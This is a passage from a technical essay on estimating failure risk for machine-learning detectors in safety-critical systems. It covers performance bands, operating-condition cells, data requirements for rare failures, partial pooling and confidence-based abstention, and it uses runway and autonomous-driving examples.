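where P is the probability that the output is within a safe range, L is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. Class A permits an unsafe output on 2.4 demands in 1,000, class B on 1 in 100,000, and class E on 2.5 in 100 million. Class E corresponds to safety integrity level 3, the second most demanding of the four levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. A limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours and four demands an hour would give the class E figure.

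These classes are too strict to divide the working range of most learned detectors. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians does not even reach class A. The runway system does better because it combines 12 images. If the images are independent, a miss rate of 0.1 per image puts the system in class A, while class B requires about 0.078 and class E about 0.03. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied driverless freight trains and concluded from the available performance data that a single learned channel cannot meet the hazard rates for level 3. They propose two independent channels and a voter that reports an obstacle if either channel does.

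Morikawa and Matsubara's example, a model that measures distance, makes the higher classes look easier to reach than they are because it assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. On that assumption, keeping errors within 1.2 metres either way would require a standard deviation of about 0.39 metres for class A and 0.22 metres for class E, which seems only moderately harder. But a learned model also makes large errors that a normal distribution does not predict. If it confuses one object in a million with the background, its error rate is 40 times the class E limit, however precise its other measurements are. Morikawa and Matsubara say that the specification is not widely used and that each industry would have to discuss whether it suits learned models.

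The IEC is now turning the specification into a full standard, and national committees had until May 2026 to vote on a draft. *Varnost strojev* (2026), the Slovenian edition of that draft, defines "loss of detection capability" as an event in which a sensor fails to detect something within its stated limits of use. According to a note, such a loss may result from a deterioration of the capability. The distinction between loss and deterioration resembles that between a miss and a degraded state, but the definition gives no figure for how much deterioration is too much.

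Statisticians often take boundaries from the data instead. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) divided variables into levels containing equal numbers of cases. This method does not use the outcome being studied, so the researchers could not tune the boundaries to produce a particular result. For a risk model, leaving out the outcome is a serious drawback. In the invented sign data, 70% of signs have a miss rate of 0.05, so two of three equal groups would contain only signs with that rate. The third would contain every sign with a higher miss rate, mixing rates from 0.05 to 0.30.

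Bands of equal width are no safer. *Real-time Traffic Accident Risk Prediction based on Frequent Pattern Tree* (2017) divided traffic measurements into three and then four equal intervals and found that the number of intervals could significantly affect how well its model predicted accidents. Four intervals worked better than three, the only other number tested.

That leaves expert judgement, which is common in practice. Kim and Kim say that earthquake analysts have historically chosen each interval's representative value by judgement, without sufficient justification. Experts are useful for questions that can't be answered from the data, such as how poor a detector must be before a crew should stop relying on it, but less useful for choosing a band's harm probability, which an analyst can calculate.

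Of these methods, starting from consequences seems best for a risk model, provided the analyst can estimate how harm depends on performance. The analyst can then use quantiles to check whether each band contains enough data.

### Keeping performance continuous

If bands cause so many problems, an analyst could avoid them. The true risk in the sign example, 0.00089, came from calculating the harm probability at each miss rate and averaging over the signs, without any boundary. With continuous data, the sum becomes an integral:

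risk = ∫ h(m) · f(m) dm,

where h(m) is the harm probability at miss rate m and f(m) describes how often each miss rate occurs. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* offers a compromise that replaces a continuous variable with two: a discrete one for the band, and a continuous one for the exact value within it. Some error remains, because the spread of values within a band can depend on other conditions. In fog, for example, most miss rates in the degraded band might be close to its upper edge.

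Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory go further and replace failure probabilities with margins. Mandelli and Wang, in *A Causal Approach to Integrate Component Health Data into System Reliability Models*, object that a failure probability averages the past experience of a whole industry and ignores the present condition of the component. They ask instead how far the component is from failure, on a scale from 1 (perfectly healthy) to 0 (failed or at its limit). In Mandelli, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of Condition-Based, Diagnostic, Prognostic, And Anomaly Detection Data into Reliability Models*, the margin for a quantity with an upper limit is

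M = (limit − measured value) / (limit − minimum value).

For the sign detector, whose miss rate has a limit of 0.124 and a minimum of 0, the margin is 0.60 at a miss rate of 0.05 and 0.19 at a miss rate of 0.10. No boundary separates "normal" from "degraded", and a maintenance engineer can watch the margin shrink.

The rule for combining margins in a fault tree depends on the type of gate. At an OR gate, where either failure is enough, the combined margin is the smaller of the two. At an AND gate, where both components must fail, it is the distance from the point where both margins are zero, √(M₁² + M₂²). Two components with margins of 0.6 and 0.2 have a combined margin of 0.2 at an OR gate and 0.63 at an AND gate. Mandelli and Wang tested the approach on a system of seven components with four separate ways of working. The system's margin started at √4 = 2 and fell to zero after eight months,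 when one component failed and left no working combination.

Mandelli and Wang warn against interpreting a margin as a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1 for a single component. When the detector's miss rate rises from 0.05 to 0.10, its margin falls by about two thirds, but its harm probability increases a hundredfold. An analyst also cannot multiply a margin by the number of signs per year to get the number of missed signs. The AND rule has a further weakness for learned models, because it would give two copies of one network with margins of 0.6 a combined margin of 0.85, although the second copy adds no protection. Margins are therefore useful for deciding when a detector needs attention, but they cannot replace probabilities in a risk estimate.

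The main argument for categories is that most decisions, such as whether to warn a crew, are categorical. The NRC's *Inspection Manual* ties its performance bands to different responses, from no additional oversight to specific action by the regulator, with a final band for an unacceptable loss of safety margin. Event trees also need a limited number of branches, and Kim and Kim point out that the discrete method works with standard software and needs little computing power.

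These arguments justify having bands, but not calculating risk from crude ones. An analyst can keep the continuous measurements, create one band for each distinct response, and calculate each band's harm probability by averaging over the measurements in it. The analyst then needs to split a band into smaller bands with the same response only if harm varies so much within it that the average would not apply to another airport or season.

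### Reporting threshold sensitivity

A useful sensitivity report begins with continuous data on how often each level of performance occurs and how likely harm is at each level. The analyst uses these data to calculate the risk without bands, as a reference. The report should also state the metric, the length of the window and the approximate number of independent observations in it.

The analyst then moves each boundary over a plausible range, which should be at least as wide as the uncertainty in the measured miss rate, and recalculates the shares and harm probabilities each time. At first, the analyst keeps the response to each band the same. The total should then match the reference. Any difference is an error in the numbers representing the bands and should be reported separately from the risk itself. Repeating the calculation with windows half as long and twice as long shows how many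 degraded labels are due to noise and how many short episodes the window hides.

The analyst should only then add the responses that depend on the state. The table includes them for the sign detector, again on the assumption that warned crews notice 90% of the signs the system misses.

| Boundary | Signs with a warning | Risk per sign | Within the limit of 0.0002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 30% | 0.000089 | Yes |
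| 0.12 | 15% | 0.000096 | Yes |
| 0.18 | 7% | 0.00014 | Yes |
| 0.22 | 3% | 0.00028 | No |

Lowering the boundary from 0.12 to 0.07 doubles the number of warnings and reduces the risk by only 7%. Raising it to 0.22 breaks the limit, because the crew no longer receive a warning for signs with a miss rate of 0.20. The report should give the point at which the decision changes, here a boundary of 0.20, and the assumptions that could move it. For example, if crews who receive more warnings pay less attention to each one, the 90% would vary between rows.

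## Dividing by operating condition when failures are rare

When a detector's miss rate changes too quickly to measure, an analyst can define the detector's states by its surroundings instead. The detector is in the state "heavy rain at night" whenever it is raining heavily at night, whether or not it has missed anything. Each such state is an operating condition, one cell in a division of the operational design domain.

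### States set by the surroundings

When a state is defined by weather, weather records show how common it is before anyone has built the detector. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) links the events in a fault tree for an automated parking system to measurable conditions. Failure to detect an object depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, the shape of the road and the car's speed, and failure to brake depends on the road surface and speed. Each condition has numerical limits; "light rain", for example, means less than 0.25 centimetres an hour. Because speed affects both events, an analyst cannot treat them as independent without first fixing the speed.

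The law of total probability joins the conditions:

P(failure) = Σ P(failure | condition j) · P(condition j), summed over all conditions j.

The formula is exact for any set of conditions that do not overlap and together cover every case. The second factor is the condition's share of demands in the scenario being assessed. Salay and colleagues note that lighting probably has nothing to do with whether a car is crossing a junction, so a general figure for how often it is dark is enough for that scenario. But rain is more common when the road is slippery, so a scenario with poor grip needs its own figure for rain. They suggest getting data on rainfall and sunlight from weather offices, and data on the colours and shapes of cars from sales statistics.

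The list is also limited to conditions that affect what the detector perceives but not how the car drives. Engineers can then study the detector and the planner separately and keep the same conditions and test sets when they retrain the detector.

### Coarse cells and fine cells

The invented figures below describe a pedestrian detector in four conditions.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure probability per encounter | Contribution |
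|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.65 | 0.001 | 0.00065 |
| Dry night | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.00040 |
| Wet day | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.00024 |
| Wet night | 0.03 | 0.040 | 0.00120 |
| **All** | **1.00** | | **0.00249** |

Wet nights account for 3% of encounters and almost half the failures. If the analyst uses only two cells, "dry" and "wet", the total failure probability stays at 0.00249, but the wet cell has an average of 0.0096, which hides the fact that wet nights are twenty times as dangerous as wet days. This matters if a delivery company buys the car and drives it mostly after dark, with shares of 0.25, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10 in the order of the table. Because 15% of encounters are still in the wet, the two-cell model again predicts 0.00249. The correct figure is 0.00555, more than twice as high.

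Finer cells avoid this error but soon contain too few encounters. A test of 10,000 encounters in the original proportions includes 300 on wet nights, with about 12 failures. If the analyst divides those 300 equally among three types of road and four levels of street lighting, each of the 12 cells contains 25 encounters and about one failure. Even if the failure probability were 4% in every cell, on average more than a third of the cells would show no failures, and an analyst might mistake them for safe conditions.

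### Fourteen missed frames out of 55

The stopped-car study by Salay and colleagues shows how much a single small cell can matter. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h (11.11 m/s) and brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s². Stopping takes about 5.5 seconds, and the detector processes ten frames a second, so it has 55 chances to detect the vehicle.

If the car stops detecting the vehicle, it stops braking and accelerates. Physical analysis and simulation put the most dangerous moment at 19.65 metres from the vehicle, when an interruption of 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a crash. At that distance, the car has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. Accelerating at 3.02 metres per second squared for 0.48 seconds brings it back up to 9.4 metres per second and leaves 15.5 metres, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop with emergency braking. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds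 up to five frames. The tracking software can bridge nine missed frames before that, so a crash requires at least 14.

Salay and colleagues count 14 or more misses among the 55 frames as a crash, even if the misses are not consecutive. This is cautious, since two separate runs of nine misses would count as a crash but do no harm. If misses are independent, the binomial formula from the runway example gives the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames. Salay and colleagues accept that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once is likely to keep missing it.

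### Three misses in 67 frames

The study has two conditions, crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and everything else. Salay and colleagues expected the detector to miss more cars in crowded scenes, but it missed slightly fewer. Since the crowded sample was small, they did not rely on the observed rates. Instead they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval,

upper bound = m + 2.58 · √(m(1 − m)/N),

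where m is the observed miss rate and N the number of frames.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Failure probability at the observed rate | 0.0000006 | 0.0000001 |
| Failure probability at the upper bound | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
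| Contribution to the total, using the bounds | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The total is 0.0000998, or about 1 in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of it, although they make up at most 4.3% of scenes and had the lower observed miss rate. At the observed rates, by contrast, failure is more likely in ordinary scenes (about 6 in 10 million) than in crowded ones (about 1 in 10 million). Raising the miss rate for crowded scenes from 4.5% to 11.0%, a factor of 2.4, makes failure almost 20,000 times as likely, because 14 misses in 55 frames are extremely unlikely at the lower rate and merely rare at the higher one.

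Salay and colleagues conservatively assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction, with junctions 500 metres apart, which means 80 approaches an hour at 40 km/h. They estimate a crash about every 125 hours using the upper bounds, and about every 21,000 hours using the observed rates. Nearly all of the difference comes from uncertainty about 67 frames.

If the analyst had not separated the crowded scenes, the detector's miss rate would be about 80 in 1,546 frames, or 5.2%, with an upper bound of 6.6%. The failure probability would then be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the figure for the divided data. Both figures are defensible, but they depend on different assumptions. Merging the cells assumes that crowding makes no difference, and separating them assumes that the 1,479 ordinary frames give no information about crowded ones.

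Even the higher figure is probably too low for its stated confidence level. The formula for the upper bound relies on a normal approximation, which Salay and colleagues consider adequate for more than 30 frames. But a miss rate of 4.5% in 67 frames means only three misses, and the approximation is poor for so few. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 15.4% instead of 11.0%. With that bound, the failure probability in crowded scenes rises from 0.002 to 0.037, and the total from 1 in 10,000 to 16 in 10,000. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals, which are more accurate for small counts and would give a bound of about 16% here.

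### How much data each cell needs

If a system's failure probability is p, the probability that it passes n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p, an analyst needs enough failure-free demands to bring this below 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

For the runway system's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, this means about 15,000 signs with no failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 24,000. Demonstrating the same limit separately in each condition, with no failures, takes about 60,000 signs for four conditions and 405,000 for 27. If the analyst wants 95% confidence that all 27 limits hold at once, each condition needs about 6.3/p demands, which roughly doubles the total.

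A rare condition can have a looser limit because it contributes less to the total failure probability. Suppose 1% of signs are in fog and the analyst allocates half of the permitted 0.0002 to fog. The failure probability in fog may then be as high as 0.01, and 300 failure-free signs are enough to support that limit. The other 99% of signs have to meet a limit of about 0.0001, which requires nearly 30,000 failure-free signs. Collecting 300 signs in fog during ordinary operation also requires about 30,000 signs in total. Even this simple division therefore doubles the data needed for a test that ignores fog.

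Measuring a miss rate per image requires a different calculation. Pai obtains the figure of 26,393 independent images from Hoeffding's inequality,

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error (0.012) and δ the permitted probability of a larger one (0.001). Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of images. The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, which makes it pessimistic, and Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer. At a miss rate of 0.1, it would need about 6,800. For 27 conditions, the two methods give roughly 713,000 and 180,000 images. Neither total allows for the similarity of neighbouring frames, so the number of recorded images would have to be much larger.

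### How conditions multiply

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) divides weather into clear, rain and fog, roads into highway, urban and rural, and time into day, dusk and night, which makes a modest 27 combinations. It also lists traffic density and speed, which would bring the total to 243 if each had three levels. According to the same paper, ISO/PAS 8800 requires well-defined coverage of the operating domain but leaves the boundaries between levels to industry standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement. Proma et al. (2025), in *SCALOFT*, list conditions for a drone in an underground mine, including dust, methane, airflow and wall materials. They arrive at thousands of combinations and conclude that simulating all of them is often infeasible.

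Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) work through a larger case at the German Aerospace Center in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Their system advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Only five variables describe its situation. They divide the difference in altitude into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, and there are nine possible previous advisories. Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 cells.

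They first reduce this number to 192,000 cells by treating the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed as single categories. They then remove situations in which a collision is physically impossible in the time left or the aircraft are already moving apart, which leaves 76,416 cells. Their existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, fall in only 2,001 of those cells, or 2.6%. The method lists the empty cells so that engineers can turn them into new test scenarios.

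Removing cells on physical grounds is sound if the assumptions about speed hold. Merging the nine previous advisories is harder to justify for a risk estimate, because a test that covers every remaining cell could still miss a failure that occurs only after one particular advisory. Stefani and colleagues also stress that covering a cell doesn't show that the system behaves correctly there. One point per cell is far too few to estimate a failure probability. Testing 76,416 cells with 15,000 demands each would take more than a billion demands.

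*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* recommends testing every combination of two or three factors instead of every combination of all of them, which requires fewer tests. Ten factors with three levels each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of levels, and each test covers 45 of those pairs. A small set of tests can therefore include rain with darkness, rain with a bend, and darkness with a bend. This is a good way to look for unexpected failures, but it cannot show how often they happen, and tests chosen to cover pairs may never combine all three conditions.

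### Borrowing data from other conditions

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging cells and separating them. The analyst predicts each cell's miss rate from the other cells, then combines the prediction with the cell's own data. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use an empirical Bayes version of this:

estimate = w · (predicted rate) + (1 − w) · (observed rate), with w = σ² / (σ² + A).

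Here σ² is the variance of the observed rate due to chance, which is large in small cells, and A is the variance of the true rates around the predictions. Suppose the miss rate predicted from the other conditions is 8% for dusk in light rain, and true rates usually fall within about two percentage points of such predictions, so A = 0.0004. If the detector missed 1 of 50 images in this condition, the observed rate is 2%, w is 0.79, and the estimate is 6.7%. With 100 misses in 5,000 images, the observed rate is the same, but w falls to 0.04 and the estimate is 2.2%.

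Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on language models answering questions in dozens to hundreds of topics. They drew small samples 1,000 times and compared the estimates with results on the full datasets. The method's average squared error was about 30% lower than with each topic's own data alone and about 20% lower than with predictions alone. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower on average. However, on most datasets its 95% intervals contained the true value only somewhat more than 90% of the time, whereas the intervals from each topic's own data reached 95%. Pooling helped least where the topics were large, and on one such benchmark its squared error was higher than with each topic's own data alone.

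Those tests measured accuracy on ordinary questions rather than rare failures, for which the method needs care. If a cell has no failures and the analyst estimates σ² from that cell alone, σ² is zero, so w is also zero and the formula gives a failure probability of zero. The examples above avoid this by calculating σ² from the predicted rate.

Pooling is also risky when one condition is much worse than the rest. Suppose the detector missed 15 of 50 images (30%) on wet nights, and the prediction was again 8%. The formula gives 12.7%, which would lower the runway system's estimated probability of missing a sign from 0.039 to 0.00023. The mistake is assuming that true rates stay close to the predictions. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives a similar estimator by assuming that the groups' true means follow a normal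 distribution, which makes extreme groups very unlikely. One of its simulated cases depends on the combination of age and race, much as a detector might fail only when it is both rainy and dark. The paper uses goodness-of-fit tests to check whether a simpler regression is adequate. When an observed rate is far above its prediction, the analyst should question the regression before accepting a lower estimate.

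*Model-based metrics* (2021), which applies partial pooling to small groups of people, adds that the estimates are correlated. If the shared model is too optimistic, it may be too optimistic about every condition at once, and adding up the conditions will not cancel the error. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021), which pools the weights given to competing statistical models, also finds that the smallest cells usually borrow most from the others. The conditions with the least data therefore depend most on the assumption that conditions resemble one another.

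Complete pooling of the crowded and ordinary frames gives a stopped-car estimate of 1 in 100,000, and no pooling gives 1 in 10,000. A partly pooled estimate would probably lie between them, but its value depends on how much miss rates vary between conditions, and two conditions are too few to measure that variation.

### Letting the data define the conditions

An analyst can let an algorithm group similar inputs into slices instead of choosing conditions in advance. Fogliato and colleagues do this for question sets without topic labels. They convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group nearby questions with a standard clustering method, and merge the smallest groups. For a detector, the same approach might reveal poor performance on wet cobblestones under orange street lamps, a condition nobody had thought to list.

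These slices are useful for finding weaknesses but awkward as states in a risk model. A car cannot detect them with a rain gauge, and weather records do not show how often they occur, so the analyst has to estimate their frequency by sorting a large sample of real driving with the same software. The analyst must also use separate data to find the slices and to estimate their failure probabilities. If an analyst searches a test set for groups on which the detector did badly, some of those results will be due to chance, and measuring miss rates on the same images will overestimate them.

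### Targeted tests and simulation

Another remedy is to collect more data where they are scarce. Engineers can test mostly in heavy rain and then weight the result by how often heavy rain occurs, because the failure rate in rain and the frequency of rain are separate factors in the law of total probability. In the stopped-car study, suppose the detector had been tested on 1,479 crowded frames instead of 67 and had again missed 4.5%. The upper bound on the miss rate would be 5.9%, and the estimated total would fall almost ninefold, from 0.0000998 to 0.0000113, without any improvement to the detector.

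The targeted frames still have to be typical of their condition. A thousand images from one storm on one street provide much less information about rain than a thousand images from many storms and streets.

Engineers can produce rare conditions on demand in simulation, but they need real-world data to learn how often those conditions occur. Dong and colleagues consider simulated evidence acceptable if engineers can justify the simulator's realism, cover enough scenarios and confirm the results with some real tests. They tested an object detector for an underwater robot in a simulated water tank, and later tested a sign detector on a physical ground robot.

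Even in simulation, plain random sampling needs several million inputs to find errors that occur on one input in a million. Multilevel splitting searches in stages. It might first find the tenth of inputs closest to causing an error, then the closest tenth of those, and so on. Six stages reach one in a million (0.1⁶ = 0.000001), and each may need only about a thousand samples. The method needs a score for how close an input is to causing an error, and it can miss failures that the score does not predict.

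### A reliability model built from tiny cells

Dong and colleagues divide inputs much more finely in a model that estimates the probability of misclassification per random input. Their cells are tiny regions of the input space, such as one image and its slight variations, instead of weather or road types. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs fall in it and what share of those inputs the classifier gets wrong. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products, which is again the law of total probability.

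If cells are very small, a person needs to label only one image in each. Images with different correct answers, such as a stop sign and a parking sign, normally differ by at least some minimum distance. If a cell is smaller than that distance, all the images in it have the same correct answer. The software can then generate many variations of the labelled image within the cell and count the errors without a human checking each one.

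Most cells, however, contain no labelled image. For these, Dong and colleagues classify random inputs from the cell and treat the classifier's most common answer as correct. They assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, and admit that this is a strong assumption if there are regions where it performs very badly. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, their model records no errors there. To be cautious, they count every input as an error in any cell that contains two different labels.

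They tried the model on three artificial datasets of points in a square, each point belonging to one of two classes.

| Dataset | Cells | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability | Test error ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.7 |
| Main example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 1.5 |

In the main example, weighting every cell equally would give an estimate of 0.0030. The true weights raise it to 0.0049 because the classifier makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

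If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error and the model's estimate measure the same quantity and should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues attribute the model's lower estimates to classifiers that are unusually robust to small changes in these simple datasets. But the gap is widest where data are sparse and narrowest where they are dense, as one would expect if voting in empty cells hides errors. The stated uncertainty does not reflect this possibility. In the main example, the upper confidence bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The published variance of 0.000004 seems to be a standard deviation, because the model's formula would put the bound at 0.0088 if it were a variance.

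Applying the method to photographs requires further assumptions. At the cell width of the main example, adding one dimension would increase the number of cells from 62,500 to 15.6 million, and a photograph has thousands of dimensions. Dong and colleagues therefore compress images to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate from these how common each image is, and test only a random sample of cells. They assume that this sampling is the main source of uncertainty and leave out errors in the estimated frequencies and in the cells' error rates. They also assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

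The model can still reveal problems that don't show up in a test score, because it tests variations on each image as well as the image itself. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated failure probability for handwritten digits, small photographs and the underwater robot. For the ground robot, the same training reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. The model therefore seems more useful for comparing detectors than for estimating the probability to use in a fault tree.

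### Conditions nobody listed

The law of total probability requires the conditions to cover every possible case, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. It instead calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design, and says that simple tree diagrams cannot adequately describe a domain as complex as a public road.

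Salay and colleagues complete their list by adding a "nominal" condition for every case in which none of the listed conditions holds. Its share is 1 minus the total of the others. This makes the shares add up to 1, but the nominal condition then mixes normal driving with hazards that nobody considered. In the stopped-car study, an overturned lorry on an empty street would count as nominal. Salay and colleagues recognise this problem and propose separating truly ordinary cases from unlisted hazards. To leave fewer hazards unlisted, they suggest a structured review in which engineers ask what could disturb each stage of machine vision.

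The study adds to the total a separate term for crashes in scenarios that the hazard analysis missed, but doesn't give it a value. A list of crash scenarios from the US road safety agency covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6% could be a starting point. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers, which is doubtful for a detector that may mistake a painted van for the sky.

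An analyst can at least put an upper bound on how often unlisted conditions occur. If 10,000 independent encounters include none outside the listed conditions, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that unlisted conditions make up no more than 0.0003 of encounters. Cautiously assuming that the detector always fails in them adds 0.0003 to the failure probability. For the runway system, that alone would exceed the limit of 0.0002 per sign, and reducing it to a tenth of the limit would take about 150,000 signs with no unlisted conditions among them. Someone would also have to review the recordings to recognise an unlisted condition, since a car can measure rain but has no instrument that detects every other condition.

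## Using confidence and abstention to define states

The detector's own scores might reveal problems in conditions nobody listed. A classifier gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and engineers usually treat the highest score as the model's confidence in its answer. If confidence fell whenever the model was likely to be wrong, whatever the reason, an analyst could define states by confidence without a complete list of conditions.

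### From a score to a decision

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier h together with a function g that gives each answer a confidence score. For a threshold τ, the system outputs h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise.

A second threshold allows three responses. A car might accept an output with a confidence of at least 0.9, pass the case to another sensor or the driver if the confidence is between 0.6 and 0.9, and refuse to use anything lower. A rejected demand is one that the system either passes on or refuses. Two numbers describe the result:

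coverage = accepted demands / all demands

selective error rate = wrong accepted demands / accepted demands

Raising the threshold lowers the coverage and should also lower the selective error rate.

Acceptance and rejection apply to single demands, so one rejected output does not show that the detector is in a degraded state, although a long run of rejections might.

### Calibration and discrimination

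A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. In general,

P(answer is right | confidence = t) = t, for every t.

To measure how far a model is from this ideal, engineers sort its answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|, summed over all bins b,

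where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and n the total.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

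A perfectly calibrated confidence score can be useless for deciding when a model should abstain. Suppose a model is right on 9,700 of 10,000 demands and always gives a confidence of 0.97. Its calibration error is zero, but every threshold accepts either all the demands or none, and the AUROC is 0.5. Another model might give 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.515 would remove all its errors.

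Recalibrating a model does little to improve abstention. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the system accepts the same demands at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, can change the order slightly. In their tests, it greatly reduced calibration error but hardly improved the choice of which answers to reject. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice more because it changed the order more.

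Gogulapati (2026) found in *ShiftGuard* that calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. For a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, he took a score based on the model's output and added a third signal, the distance between each image and typical examples of its predicted class. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.019, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.924 to 0.881.

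### Four outcomes for 10,000 demands

Suppose a detector makes 300 errors in 10,000 demands, and the threshold rejects 800 of its outputs, including 210 of the errors. The system accepts the other 9,200 outputs, so coverage is 92%. Of these, 90 are wrong, so the selective error rate is 90/9,200 = 0.98%, compared with 3% without the threshold. The system also rejects 590 correct outputs.

The table sets this invented example beside Gogulapati's results for 10,000 real images, with the 1,000 least confident answers rejected.

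| | Invented example | Gogulapati's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right | 9,110 | 8,717 |
| Accepted, wrong | 90 | 283 |
| Rejected, right | 590 | 575 |
| Rejected, wrong | 210 | 425 |
| Coverage | 92% | 90% |
| Selective error rate | 0.98% | 3.14% |
| Share of errors rejected | 70% | 60% |

Each demand has exactly one of the four outcomes, so their probabilities add up to one. While driving, the car can record only whether it accepted an output, so someone has to label a sample of the demands afterwards to find out which outputs were right.

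The selective error rate applies only to accepted demands. An analyst who starts from all demands needs the share that the system accepts and gets wrong, which is 0.92 × 0.0098 = 0.9%. The relative difference between the two rates is small here but grows as coverage falls. When Gogulapati's classifier accepted only its 5,000 most confident answers, 8 were wrong, which is 0.16% of the accepted images but 0.08% of all images.

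### When abstention is a failure

Whether the 800 rejections make the system safer depends on what happens to them. Let q be the probability that a rejected demand still ends in failure, because the driver reacts too late or the second sensor misses the same pedestrian. The expected number of failures is then

90 + 800q.

Without the threshold there would be 300 failures. If q is 0.05, the threshold reduces them to 130. If nothing can take over and every rejection ends in failure, there are 890, almost three times as many as without the threshold. The number of failures is the same with or without the threshold when q = 210/800 = 0.26, the error rate among the rejected demands. Pan and colleagues count every justified abstention by a generative system as a success, which assumes that q is zero in those cases.

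Rejecting a demand helps only if the model is more likely to fail on it than the fallback is. Suppose the fallback's failure probability, q, is 0.15 for every rejected demand. The confidence threshold reduces failures from 300 to 210, but the model's error rate on demands just below the threshold might be only 0.10. Accepting those demands would reduce failures further. The best threshold therefore depends on the fallback as well as the model.

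### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Gogulapati also chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee. He fixed a list of candidate thresholds in advance and applied them to 1,000 labelled images held out from training. For each threshold, he counted the errors among the accepted images and calculated an upper confidence bound on the error rate. He then chose the threshold with the highest coverage among those with a bound below 5%.

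With one standard score, the chosen threshold accepted 846 of the 1,000 images, and the predictions for 15 of those were wrong (1.8%). The upper bound on the error rate was 4.03%, well above the observed rate, because it had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once. On 10,000 new images, coverage was 84.8% and the selective error rate was 2.05%. With only 250 labelled images, coverage dropped to 70.8%, and when the score included the distance signal, no threshold met the 5% limit. These results come from a single training run. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same source as the labelled ones, and Gogulapati did not test it on images from other sources.

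### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one. In the standard version, engineers run the model on labelled images it has not seen before and record the score it gives each right answer. They then find the score that the right answer reached in 90% of cases, with a small correction for sample size. For a new image, the system lists every answer that reaches this score. If new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. An analyst could count an image as accepted if its list has one answer and as passed on if the list is longer.

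Researchers also call this 90% "coverage", although it does not measure how often the system abstains. It also does not limit the selective error rate. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 lists omit the right answer and 8,000 lists contain only one answer. All 1,000 omissions could be among those 8,000, which would make the selective error rate 12.5%.

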